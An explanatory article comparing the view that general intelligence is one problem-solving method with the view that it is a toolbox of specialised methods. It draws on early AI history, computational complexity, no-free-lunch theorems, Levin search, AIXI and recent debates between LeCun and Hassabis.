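# Is general intelligence a set of specialised tools or a single problem-solving method?

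## What are the two views of general intelligence?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and act well across many kinds of task, including tasks that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the learner for. Humans are the standard example. People learn chemical engineering and bookkeeping without being born with an instinct for either, and no other primate learns them. Researchers disagree about what produces this breadth.

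According to the unified view, general intelligence relies mainly on one method, not a composite of narrower ones, to solve most problems that matter. According to the toolbox view, general intelligence is a framework that selects, generates and combines specialised methods. Psychologists also use "general intelligence" for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. This tendency concerns differences between people, whereas the two views are about how any general intelligence works, human or artificial.

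### The compact and ensemble hypotheses

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out the disagreement fairly precisely. It starts from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation", meaning the ability to find good solutions in many domains using a reasonable amount of resources.

Universal methods are easy to find if they don't have to be efficient, because random guessing eventually solves every search problem that has a finite number of candidate answers. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million by random guessing takes hundreds of thousands of looks on average. Binary search, which repeatedly checks the middle of the list and discards the half that cannot contain the name, takes about 20. It is fast because the list is in alphabetical order, and it fails on a shuffled list.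 Binary search is a specialised method, meaning a procedure that works well on one class of problems because it exploits the structure of that class.

The essay's "compact" hypothesis, which corresponds to the unified view, is that some non-composite algorithms are efficient across the domains that occur in the real world. The essay's looser versions require only that the algorithms work for most important problems, or that they work better in more common or useful domains. All versions allow the algorithms to fail on contrived problems, so theorems about performance averaged over every conceivable problem do not settle the question on their own.

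*Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, another forum post, takes a strong form of this position. It claims that nearly all human minds contain "the algorithm for general intelligence", and that people fall short of superintelligence because the brain has limited computing power and the algorithm cannot freely rewrite the rest of the mind, including its instincts. One common argument for the position is that humans are better than chimpanzees at shipbuilding, metalwork and spear fighting, although evolution cannot have prepared them for each trade separately, so the trades must have some mental work in common. This is a good reason to think that the trades draw on some shared capacity, but that capacity need not solve the problems itself, because a shared ability to acquire skills would produce the same pattern.

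The "ensemble" hypothesis corresponds to the toolbox view. Under this hypothesis, efficient, universal, non-composite algorithms either do not exist or exist only in versions that are far too slow or too limited in range. Good performance across domains comes from combining many narrow methods, some of which may serve several domains, and a single domain may need more than one. The general part is a procedure that takes some examples from a new class of problems and returns the methods to use on it, with rules for combining their results. The essay describes this mathematically, without assuming that a mind stores every method it might need, since a mind could also build a method when a problem requires one.

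The essay describes itself as exploratory. It treats the two hypotheses as ends of a spectrum and offers the guess that real intelligences would cluster near one end or the other.

Joining methods together is itself hard. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a LessWrong essay from 2014, illustrates this with invented numbers. In its example, a mind has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. A generalist with scores of 10, 10 and 10 is assumed to take as much effort to build as a specialist with 100, 5 and 5, but the specialist has a power of 2,500 and the generalist only 1,000. If a social specialist and a spatial specialist were joined but fitted together badly, the pair might score only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone.

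The example uses stipulated numbers, so it shows nothing about real minds, but it does identify something the toolbox view has to explain, which is how methods are combined. A commenter on the 2014 essay replied that a good way of combining them already exists. The weighted majority algorithm takes several predictors of the same event, gives each a weight, and lowers the weight of those that turn out wrong. The response was that the hard case is combining methods from different areas. A program that holds conversations and a program that forecasts share prices do not predict the same event, so the algorithm cannot combine them.

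### A general way of learning specialised methods

One reader of *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* objected that two hypotheses were too few, and described three kinds of agent. A simple agent applies a single process to every task. A universally adaptable agent needs special-purpose processes, but can generate them for new tasks. A fixed ensemble has special-purpose processes and can do little that those processes don't cover. The reader suggested that, for many purposes, it matters most whether an agent is a fixed ensemble, because only a fixed ensemble gets stuck on new tasks.

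The essay's author answered that the ensemble hypothesis had mostly meant the adaptable agent all along. There are too many possible classes of problem for a fixed set of methods to cover.

This intermediate position has features of both views. Once the adaptable agent has learned chess, typing and French, it has separate machinery for each, as the toolbox view would suggest, but all of that machinery came from one learning process, which resembles the unified view. A comment on the 2014 essay had already proposed something similar, a "skill acquisition module" that has no general intelligence of its own but generates specialised modules for particular domains. The commenter suspected that the human version has limits, and that people learn a domain well only if they can map it onto a form of thinking the brain already supports.

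The reader who described the three agents also argued that this kind of agent is suited to the world. The argument treats possible solutions as points on a landscape, with better solutions higher up. If the landscape is a single broad hill hidden under many random bumps, a simple method that works out the shape of the hill does about as well as anything could. If it is a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes, there is much more to exploit, but an agent has to find each spike and deal with it separately. A world can therefore be full of regularities and still favour many methods over one. The reader suggested that the real world may call for "a general way of learning domain-specific optimizers".

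### From the General Problem Solver to expert systems

Early AI researchers tried to build a system based on the unified view. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, produced its first proof of a theorem in symbolic logic, but all its methods were specific to logic. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a review of Newell's career, the three wanted a single system that could model human behaviour in many domains, so that they would not have to keep writing a new program for each task. In 1957 they began work on this system, the General Problem Solver (GPS).

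GPS kept its knowledge of a problem separate from its strategy for solving it. The user supplied the objects, the permitted operations and the goal, and GPS always used the same strategy, means-ends analysis. It compared its current state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an operation that reduced differences of that kind. If the current state did not allow the operation, GPS set a subgoal of reaching a state that did.

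*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) illustrated the idea with a simple equation. With numbers filled in, it might be 5X + 3 = 2X + 9. A solution has the form "X = some number". The equation differs from that form because it has 2X on the right, and subtracting 2X from both sides gives 3X + 3 = 9. The 3 on the left is another difference, and subtracting it from both sides gives 3X = 6. Dividing both sides by 3 gives X = 2.

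This example is unusually easy because only one operation makes sense at each step. In most problems, several look promising. If each state leads to B others, looking D steps ahead means examining about B^D states. With ten options at each of twelve steps, that is a trillion states. GPS could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg under fixed rules, but on practical problems its search grew too large for any computer to finish.

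Newell and Simon classed means-ends analysis among the "weak methods", which slow the growth of a search without preventing it. A system resorts to them when it knows too little about a problem's structure to avoid searching. They said that the search branches in scheduling and the travelling salesman problem, but not in linear programming (maximising a quantity under linear constraints), where every step leads towards the solution.

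Newell and Simon drew a similar lesson from chess. They thought brute force was an unpromising route to good play, because programs of the time examined up to a million branches or more before a move, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. They were wrong about chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching roughly 200 million positions a second. But Deep Blue only played chess, so its win did little to support the idea of one method for everything.

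By the time of this lecture, the inventors of GPS believed that no single principle underlies all intelligence, just as no vital principle makes matter alive. They did think that all intelligent systems share the ability to store and manipulate symbols.

Edward Feigenbaum, who led a research group at Stanford, went further in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), arguing that general problem-solvers are too weak to serve as the basis of high-performance systems and that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge. He thought the same was true of people. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to also be an expert algebraist. His group built expert systems, which Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) define in *Expert Systems* as programs that apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to problem solving.

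One of Feigenbaum's examples was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers talked with a specialist for less than 50 hours and drew 55 if-then rules from those conversations and 100 of the specialist's cases. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the two diagnoses had to match. PUFF succeeded at a narrow task, and Feigenbaum was reporting on his own group's work.

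PUFF also had a general part, its reasoning engine. Its engineers took this from MYCIN, an earlier program for infectious diseases, and replaced the rules about infections with rules about lungs. The engine worked backwards from possible conclusions to the evidence that would support them. It did this equally well for both branches of medicine, but the specialist knowledge had to be collected from scratch.

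Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, gave the toolbox view its best-known statement in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as a large collection of simple "agents", none of them intelligent alone. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent for building calls on an agent for adding a block, which in turn calls on agents for finding, grasping and placing. Minsky thought intelligence came from the way the agents are organised, and he expected no single principle to explain it. The book outlines a theory but reports no measured results like those Feigenbaum had for PUFF.

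Newell meanwhile kept looking for a single architecture. His last major project, Soar, combined general problem solving with learning. When Soar resolved a difficulty by searching, it stored the result as a new rule so that it didn't have to repeat the search. This is close to the intermediate position, because a single mechanism gradually adds specialised rules to the system.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

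People arguing about the two views often treat three questions as one: whether the program behind a general intelligence is short, whether its working parts are specialised, and whether skill gained in one domain transfers to others. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily settle the others.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, shows how a short program can still have many parts. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express, and chooses the action with the best expected result. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition fits on a line or two. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* still classes it as not compact, without explaining why. A plausible reason is that AIXI's predictions come from a weighted mixture of countless separate predictors, most of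 them useful in very few environments.

Learning complicates this further, because a program that starts as a few pages of code can acquire an enormous store of knowledge. Its length therefore depends on when one measures it.

Whether an agent is made of specialised parts does not determine how much it transfers what it learns from one field to another. An agent that used one method for everything would still learn facts about chess positions that are useless in Go. An agent made of specialised parts might use the same part for arithmetic in accounting and physics, and would then show some transfer between them.

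| | Unified view | Toolbox view | General learner of specialised methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the program short? | Usually expected, though the view does not require it | The framework may be short, but framework and methods together are long | Short before learning, long afterwards |
| Are the working parts specialised? | No | Yes | Yes, after learning |
| Does skill transfer? | Widely, apart from facts peculiar to one domain | Only between domains that share a method | The ability to learn transfers, while finished skills mostly do not |

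The essay is mainly about transfer, because of what it implies for the pace of AI progress. Its author and the reader who proposed the three agents agreed that a better learning process would help an adaptable agent in every domain. The reader counted this as a form of general improvement. The author replied that a better learner picks up the next domain faster but, unlike an agent with one universal method, does not become more accurate in all the domains it already knows.

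### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Both views depend on a notion of efficiency, which the theory of computational complexity makes exact. In this theory, a problem is a general question and an instance is one case of it. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest tour that visits every city in a set once and returns to the start. One instance is a particular set of twenty cities and the distances between them. The theory concerns how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as its instances get larger.

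The most obvious method is to measure every tour. With 20 cities, there are 19 choices for the first stop after the start, then 18, and so on. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 tours, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would take nearly two years to check them all.

Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better method in 1962. It rests on the fact that if the best tour passes through some group of cities and then leaves from city i, the part of the tour up to i must itself be the shortest way of covering that group and ending at i. Otherwise a shorter way could take its place and improve the whole tour. The method therefore builds up a table. Let C(S, j) be the length of the shortest route that leaves the starting city, visits every city in the set S once and ends at city j, and let d(i, j) be the distance from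 i to j. Then, for sets of two or more cities,

C(S, j) = the smallest value of C(S without j, i) + d(i, j), over every city i in S other than j.

The method fills in the table for small sets first and uses those entries to fill in the larger ones. With n cities there are roughly 2ⁿ sets, up to n possible last cities for each set, and up to n candidates for the city before the last, which makes about n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities this is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which takes less than a second at a billion steps a second.

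Held and Karp's method counts as specialised because it exploits the structure of tours. But it uses a general technique, dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems once and stores the answers. Biologists use the same technique to compare DNA sequences. Whether dynamic programming is one method or many depends on how abstractly one describes it, and the same is true of the general learner.

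The improved method still becomes too slow as cities are added. At 60 cities it needs about 4 × 10²¹ steps, which would take over 100,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only nine or ten more cities in the same time. Other methods solve many 60-city instances quickly, but no known method's running time stays manageable on all instances as the number of cities grows.

"Manageable" here has the standard meaning of polynomial time, which means that the running time never exceeds some fixed power of the input size. Finding the shortest route between two cities, rather than a tour of all of them, takes about n² steps for n cities, or 3,600 for 60 cities. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

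NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check when someone supplies a suitable proof. "Is there a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone given such a tour can add up its distances. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most computer scientists expect that they are not.

Computer scientists compare the difficulty of two problems using a reduction, a fast translation of one problem's instances into another's that preserves the answer. Suppose a country has n towns, with roads between some pairs, and a traveller wants to know whether a round trip along the roads can visit every town exactly once. If we set the distance between two towns at 1 when a road joins them and at 2 otherwise, a tour of length n exists exactly when the round trip does. A fast method for the travelling salesman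 problem would therefore also answer the traveller's question quickly.

Every other problem in NP reduces to the round-trip problem. The travelling salesman problem is therefore NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Its yes-or-no version is both NP-hard and in NP, which makes it NP-complete. If P and NP differ, NP-hard problems are intractable, because no method can solve every instance of one in polynomial time.

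The qualification "on every instance" matters because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, the hardest instance of each size. Many instances are easy. For example, if 60 towns stand around the shore of a circular lake and distances are straight lines across the water, the shortest tour visits the towns in order around the shore. A delivery firm could have a method that quickly finds the best tour for every round its drivers will ever make, even though the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard.

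## Could one method solve every problem?

Unlike NP-hardness, which concerns one problem at a time, two other theorems concern methods for all problems at once. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a single short program that solves every problem with quickly checkable answers as fast as the best program for that problem, apart from a constant factor. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. These theorems can both be correct, despite seeming to contradict each other, because they rest on different definitions of a problem and different measures of success. People who argue about general intelligence still appeal to both kinds of result.

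### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied "black-box" search, in which the searcher can test possible answers but cannot see why one is better than another. A function f gives each point in a finite set X a value from a finite set Y. A search method picks a point, receives its value, and uses all the values so far to pick the next point. A company that tests mixtures of chemicals for a new drug is in roughly this position. Wolpert and Macready counted only the number of different points a method tests, not the computing time between tests or repeat visits to a point.

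Let V(f, m, a) be the sequence of values that method a finds in its first m tests of f, and let c be any rule that turns such a sequence into a score. For any two methods a and b and any score k,

Σ δ(k, c(V(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(V(f, m, b))),

where both sums run over every function f from X to Y, and δ is 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side is therefore a count of the functions on which a method scores exactly k. The theorem takes this form in the work of Igel and Toussaint, *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* (2001).

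The smallest interesting case has three points, each either true or false, so there are eight possible functions. The aim is to find a true point in as few tests as possible. Method A tests the points in the order 1, 2, 3, and method B tests them in the order 3, 2, 1.

| Values at points 1, 2 and 3 | Tests needed by A | Tests needed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none to find | none to find |
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
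| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

Method A does better on two functions, method B does better on two others, and they tie on the rest. Each method finds a true point on its first test for four functions, on its second for two, and on its third for one.

A method that adapts to its results does no better. Suppose it has tested points 1 and 2 and found both true. Only the functions 110 and 111 fit these results, so the third point is as likely to be false as true. In general, |Y|^(|X| − m) functions fit any sequence of m values, whichever points the method tested, so the values already found give no information about the others.

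Hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring point, therefore finds the highest point no sooner on average than hill descending, which moves to the worst. Any method that beats random search on some functions must do worse than random search on the rest.

Similar theorems hold for learning from examples. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), all classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) have the same average error on new cases if every possible probability distribution counts equally. Data scientists often choose between learning programs by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and keeping the program that predicts it best. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), without some assumption about which problems are likely, keeping the program that predicts the held-back data worst works just as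 well.

### Why structure breaks the theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. If every function in a set is equally likely, the theorem holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set always gives a function in the set. For example, if each function is written as a string of its values, {100, 010, 001} is closed, but {100, 010} is not, because 100 can be shuffled into 001.

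Few sets are closed. On three points, a closed set must contain all or none of the functions with a given number of 1s. There are four such groups, so 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. On eight points, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives a share of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵ (the paper prints a smaller figure). But they acknowledge that the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice.

Their better argument is that in real problems, neighbouring points usually have similar values. On a map of heights in gentle countryside, two points a metre apart never differ by hundreds of metres. If the heights are shuffled, a hilltop may land beside a river bed, and the map then no longer shows gentle countryside. In the same way, shuffling can take a function out of any set defined by a limit on steepness, as long as some function in the set has two points whose values differ by more than the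 limit allows between neighbours.

The same applies to the three-point example if the points lie in a row and true points are always adjacent, which rules out 101. The seven remaining functions are not closed under shuffling, because shuffling 110 can give the excluded 101. Point 2 is true in four of them and point 1 in only three. Over the six functions with a true point, starting in the middle takes 1.5 tests on average and starting at an end takes 1.67. Starting in the middle is now slightly better because it exploits the structure of this class.

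Wolpert and Macready describe this as alignment. A method's average performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the problems it faces. If all problems are equally likely, every method matches equally well.

Researchers disagree about whether equal probabilities deserve any special status. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) recounts the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's objection that people who weight all sequences of outcomes equally are "strongly biased", because they have assumed in advance that the world is irregular and that nobody can learn from experience. Wolpert agrees that unequal probabilities explain why some methods do better in the real world, but he argues that anyone who relies on particular probabilities should formally justify them.

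The no-free-lunch theorem does not refute the view that general intelligence is a single problem-solving method, because that view only concerns problems that matter. However, the theorem shows that no learner can do better than chance without an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that makes it prefer some explanations of its data to others. Defenders of the single-method view therefore have to argue that one bias suits most of the problems that occur.

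### Levin's universal search

Levin's theorem concerns problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Factoring a large number is an example, since anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them.

If nobody knows which of two programs will solve a problem faster, a computer can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) explains how Levin's method extends this to all programs. There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all get equal shares of the computer's time. Instead, a program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, which is one eighth for a 3-bit program and 1/1,024 for a 10-bit one. No program on the list is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1.

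The search works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i − l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets two. Most programs print nonsense or never stop, so the search limits their steps and checks whatever they print. If no answer passes, phase 11 gives each of these programs twice as many steps.

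Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound on Levin's method. If a program of l bits solves the problem, the search finishes within about

2ˡ × (the program's running time + the time to check its answer).

Universal search doesn't require anyone to know the program in advance. But for a 50-bit program, which is only about six typed characters, it can take 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as long as running the program itself. If the program ran in one second, the search could take 36 million years, and each extra bit would double that.

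However, the factor stays the same as the instances get larger. It is 10¹⁵ for both a ten-digit number and a thousand-digit number, so the search slows down at the same rate as the best program. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), a reissue of an older paper, Levin describes a search that takes candidate answers in order of a single quantity, which is the length of a program that produces the answer plus the logarithm of the program's running time, minimised over programs. No other method for search problems is faster by more than a constant factor. *The program is still there* (2026), a preprint on program search, still treats Levin's bound as standard.

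If P equals NP, Levin's universal search already finds a tour under 1,000 kilometres in polynomial time whenever one exists, although nobody has identified the fast algorithm among the programs it runs. If P and NP differ, no method, including Levin's, can do this in polynomial time in every case.

Hutter credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants of universal search. These rely on a well-chosen programming language, training problems of increasing difficulty, and subroutines reused from earlier, simpler problems. So a growing store of more specialised methods helped make the search practical.

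### Hutter's fastest algorithm and AIXI

Hutter's 2002 algorithm removes the need for quick checking and reduces the large multiplying factor to five. It applies to problems with a formal specification, and its speed is compared only with that of programs that could be proved correct. The comparison must be restricted in this way because some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones.

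The algorithm divides its time between three processes:

- The first gets 10 per cent of the time. It goes through all possible mathematical proofs and picks out those showing that some program solves the problem within some time limit.
- The second also gets 10 per cent. It works out these limits for the instance at hand and records the program with the lowest limit.
- The third gets 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest limit so far for one step, then starts again with two steps, then four, and so on, changing programs when a better one turns up.

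For any provably correct program p with a provable time limit t(x) on instance x, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to compute t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. Time limits are usually quick to compute, so on large instances the first term dominates. Hutter illustrates this with the multiplication of two n × n tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer one takes a constant times n^2.81. Nobody knows whether a method taking a constant times n² log n steps exists. If one does, and if someone could prove that it works, Hutter's algorithm already comes within a factor of about five of it on large enough tables.

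The drawback is the size of the constant c, which doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof. For a 1,000-bit proof, which is about as long as a sentence, c is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous". He also points out that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, which include much of what people use their intelligence for, such as running a school.

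Combining Hutter's short algorithm with the formal definition of a problem gives a program only slightly longer than the definition. On large instances, almost no provably correct program is more than five times faster. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a problem is also among the shortest that provably solve it. A short program is therefore weak evidence that general intelligence is a single problem-solving method.

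AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, extends this approach from single problems to whole environments. Each explanation is a program whose weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards any program that has made wrong predictions. A computable version considers only programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps. Hutter states that this version is superior to any other agent within the same limits and takes about t × 2ˡ steps per decision. If l is 50 and t is a billion, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 36 million years for each decision.

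Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, notes that such agents are optimal only in a weak sense, but some approximations work in practice. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published an approximation that learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. To make it fast enough, they replaced the set of all programs with a much narrower family of predictors.

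Levin's search, Hutter's algorithm and AIXI are all short, and they all rely on working through every possible tool. When a 50-bit program solves a problem, Levin's search spends only about one step in 10¹⁵ running that program. On a large instance, Hutter's algorithm spends most of its time running one specialised program that it found earlier. A supporter of the unified view could call each of these a single method, but the unified view also requires the method to be efficient and not composed of narrower ones. All three are closer to the framework in the toolbox view, except that they start with no knowledge of which tools are worth trying.

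### Weighting problems by simplicity

The two theorems are consistent where both apply. Consider a black-box function over 2⁵⁰ points whose best point is in a random place. A program that prints the best point must contain its address, which takes about 50 bits, so Levin's factor for that program is about 2⁵⁰. Universal search therefore does no better than testing the points one by one, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. It does better only if a short program finds the answer quickly, and nearly all functions are too random to have such a program.

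Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, compares two ways of weighting problems. If all outcomes have equal weight, no agent can be better than another overall (the no-free-lunch result), so "general intelligence" means nothing. The other way is to weight problems by the length of the shortest program that generates them, as AIXI does with explanations. Hernández-Orallo finds this more natural for a world with physical laws. He also argues that equal weighting cannot describe the world in which animals and computers learn, because learning evidently works for both.

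Simplicity weights depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two. But each extra bit halves the weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million. Someone has to choose the language, and that choice can heavily favour some problems.

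Some searches are hard even if simpler problems are more likely. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, proved that giving simpler problems more weight makes some search methods better than others, provided the set of points is large enough. They also proved that the advantage over random search is at most a constant factor, so the average number of tests needed to find the best point still grows in proportion to the number of points.

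They attribute this to functions that are simple to describe but hard to search. A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, only one of which opens it. Describing the lock takes about 13 bits for the combination and a few more to specify that it is a lock, whereas a random true/false function over 10,000 points needs about 10,000 bits. The lock therefore gets a large weight. But a wrong setting gives no clue about the right one, so every method needs about 5,000 attempts on average.

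A more general reason is that, for any search method a computer can run, a program only slightly longer than the method can find the function on which it does worst. The program simulates the method on every function and compares the results. Because the program is so short, the worst function keeps a fixed share of the weight however large the search becomes. That share may be tiny, around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a 100-bit method, so this argument still allows large practical differences between methods, as Everitt and colleagues stress.

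Favouring simplicity helps more with prediction than with search. According to Hutter, a predictor that gives more weight to simpler possibilities quickly learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued similarly that real datasets are much simpler than they would be if all possible datasets were equally likely, and that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that untrained language models with random parameters tended to generate simple sequences. This supports the unified view, at least for learning, because a broad bias towards simplicity seems to suit many domains.

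Learning also saves much storage. Hernández-Orallo compares two systems that can solve every task whose shortest solution has at most a given number of bits. One stores all the solutions and the other searches for them. If the limit is 50 bits, the first needs about 10¹⁷ bits of memory, or 14 million gigabytes, while the second stores almost nothing. If difficulty also includes running time, the second system needs about 34 million steps for a task in the middle of the range and about 10¹⁵ for one at the top. These figures assume that the solutions have nothing in common. Real systems can do better by storing shared parts and combining them.

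### The LeCun–Hassabis dispute

In December 2025 two well-known AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder quotes both in its news report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He said humans only seem general to themselves. For example, he thinks they play chess badly because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play.

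Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said brains and AI foundation models come close to this. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

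The theoretical part of Hassabis's reply is a weak defence of general intelligence. Levin's search can also find any program, given enough time and memory, but it may need 36 million years to find one the length of a short word. An ordinary laptop running the right program would also meet this theoretical standard. Intelligence depends on how much time and data the learning takes. His point about inventing chess is better, because it concerns what people have achieved with the resources they have. It is a version of the argument from shipbuilding and metalwork, and has the same limit, since a shared ability to acquire specialised skills would explain these achievements equally well.

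LeCun's chess example shows that people play far below the best possible level, which Hassabis accepted. But it does not settle the question either, because a system can be mediocre at many things and still use one method for all of them.

### The case for specialisation

In February 2026 LeCun and three colleagues set out a longer version of his argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They propose that researchers stop aiming for artificial general intelligence and aim instead for systems that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. Researchers would measure progress by how fast a system learns something new.

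One of their arguments is that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy E equally among n tasks, each task gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A system that puts all its energy into a few tasks should therefore beat one that tries to cover everything. They see the same trade-off in biology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them.

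The energy argument assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. But a child who learns to add puts in a fixed effort and can then do an unlimited number of sums. If many tasks share a method, learning it once helps with all of them. The unified view is that most important tasks do share a method, so the energy argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

Hernández-Orallo had already suggested another answer to the problem of limited resources. He defined a general agent as one that solves nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty and few beyond it. A finite agent can therefore be perfectly general even if that level is modest. The definition also separates generality from average performance. An agent that scores about 0.8 on each of five equally difficult tasks is more general than one that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth, although both average 0.8.

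Goldfeder and colleagues also point to negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. Training a neural network adjusts its parameters after each batch of examples. If two tasks use the same parameters but call for opposite adjustments, the network may end up worse at both than two separate networks would be. Tasks can also compete for the network's limited capacity. But they accept that tasks with a common structure can help each other.

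Some researchers who favour specialisation use protein folding as their main example, arguing that one AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. They expect a system that did both to be worse at proteins than AlphaFold, a specialised program for predicting protein structures, unless it "internally recovers specialization". They count models that send each input to only some of their parameters as examples of such internal specialisation. They also argue that planning is intractable in the worst case for a system that must handle arbitrary environments.

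Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for internal specialisation, so their arguments count more against a single undivided method than against a single general system. One system that folded proteins and laundry equally well using separate internal parts would be a general system made of specialised tools. Goldfeder and colleagues also agree with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but they expect a system that concentrates on proteins to keep its advantage. This is close to the idea of a general learner that produces specialised methods, although they doubt that any one architecture will be enough.

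### Counting the functions a mind can represent

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, they have finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions.

Even a very large AI model can represent only a tiny fraction of the ways to answer a true/false question about a string of 50 bits. A model with a trillion 32-bit parameters has 3.2 × 10¹³ bits, so its parameters have at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹³) settings, each of which computes one function. The question has 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, possible inputs. Each input can have either answer, so there are about 2^(1.1 × 10¹⁵) possible functions. The model can represent fewer than one in 2^(10¹⁵) of them, and 2^(10¹⁵) is a number with about 300 trillion digits.

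By this count, the trillion-parameter model could at best represent every function of 44 bits, and making it a thousand times larger would raise that limit only to 54 bits.

The same limit applies to a set of specialised tools, because any finite set of tools also has a finite number of settings. The counting argument therefore favours neither view. It does refute the claim that a finite system could learn every possible function, but the unified view does not depend on that claim.

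It also matters little for the problems that people face. Nearly all of the missing functions have no description much shorter than a full table of their answers, which would fill about 140,000 gigabytes, and learning part of the table would not help with the rest. The questions that people ask about 50-bit strings usually have much shorter descriptions. For example, a few lines of code can test whether a number below 2⁵⁰ is prime.

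But a function with a short description can still be hard to learn. If a message is encrypted with a secret 128-bit key, the first bit of the encrypted message is a simple function of the original, yet a good cipher, like the combination lock, gives almost no useful clues, and nobody knows an efficient way to predict that bit from examples.

Some problems are easy for simple programs but beyond people. Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of thousands of cat and dog photographs, using the same rearrangement for each. The pictures lose no information, but people see only noise because human vision relies on neighbouring points belonging together. A basic neural network that connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer learns the shuffled pictures as well as the originals, since it makes no assumption about which pixels are neighbours. Blind spots like this are better evidence for LeCun's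 claim about human specialisation than the number of possible functions, because they involve problems that a modest program can learn to solve.

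## Are NP-hard problems one problem or many?

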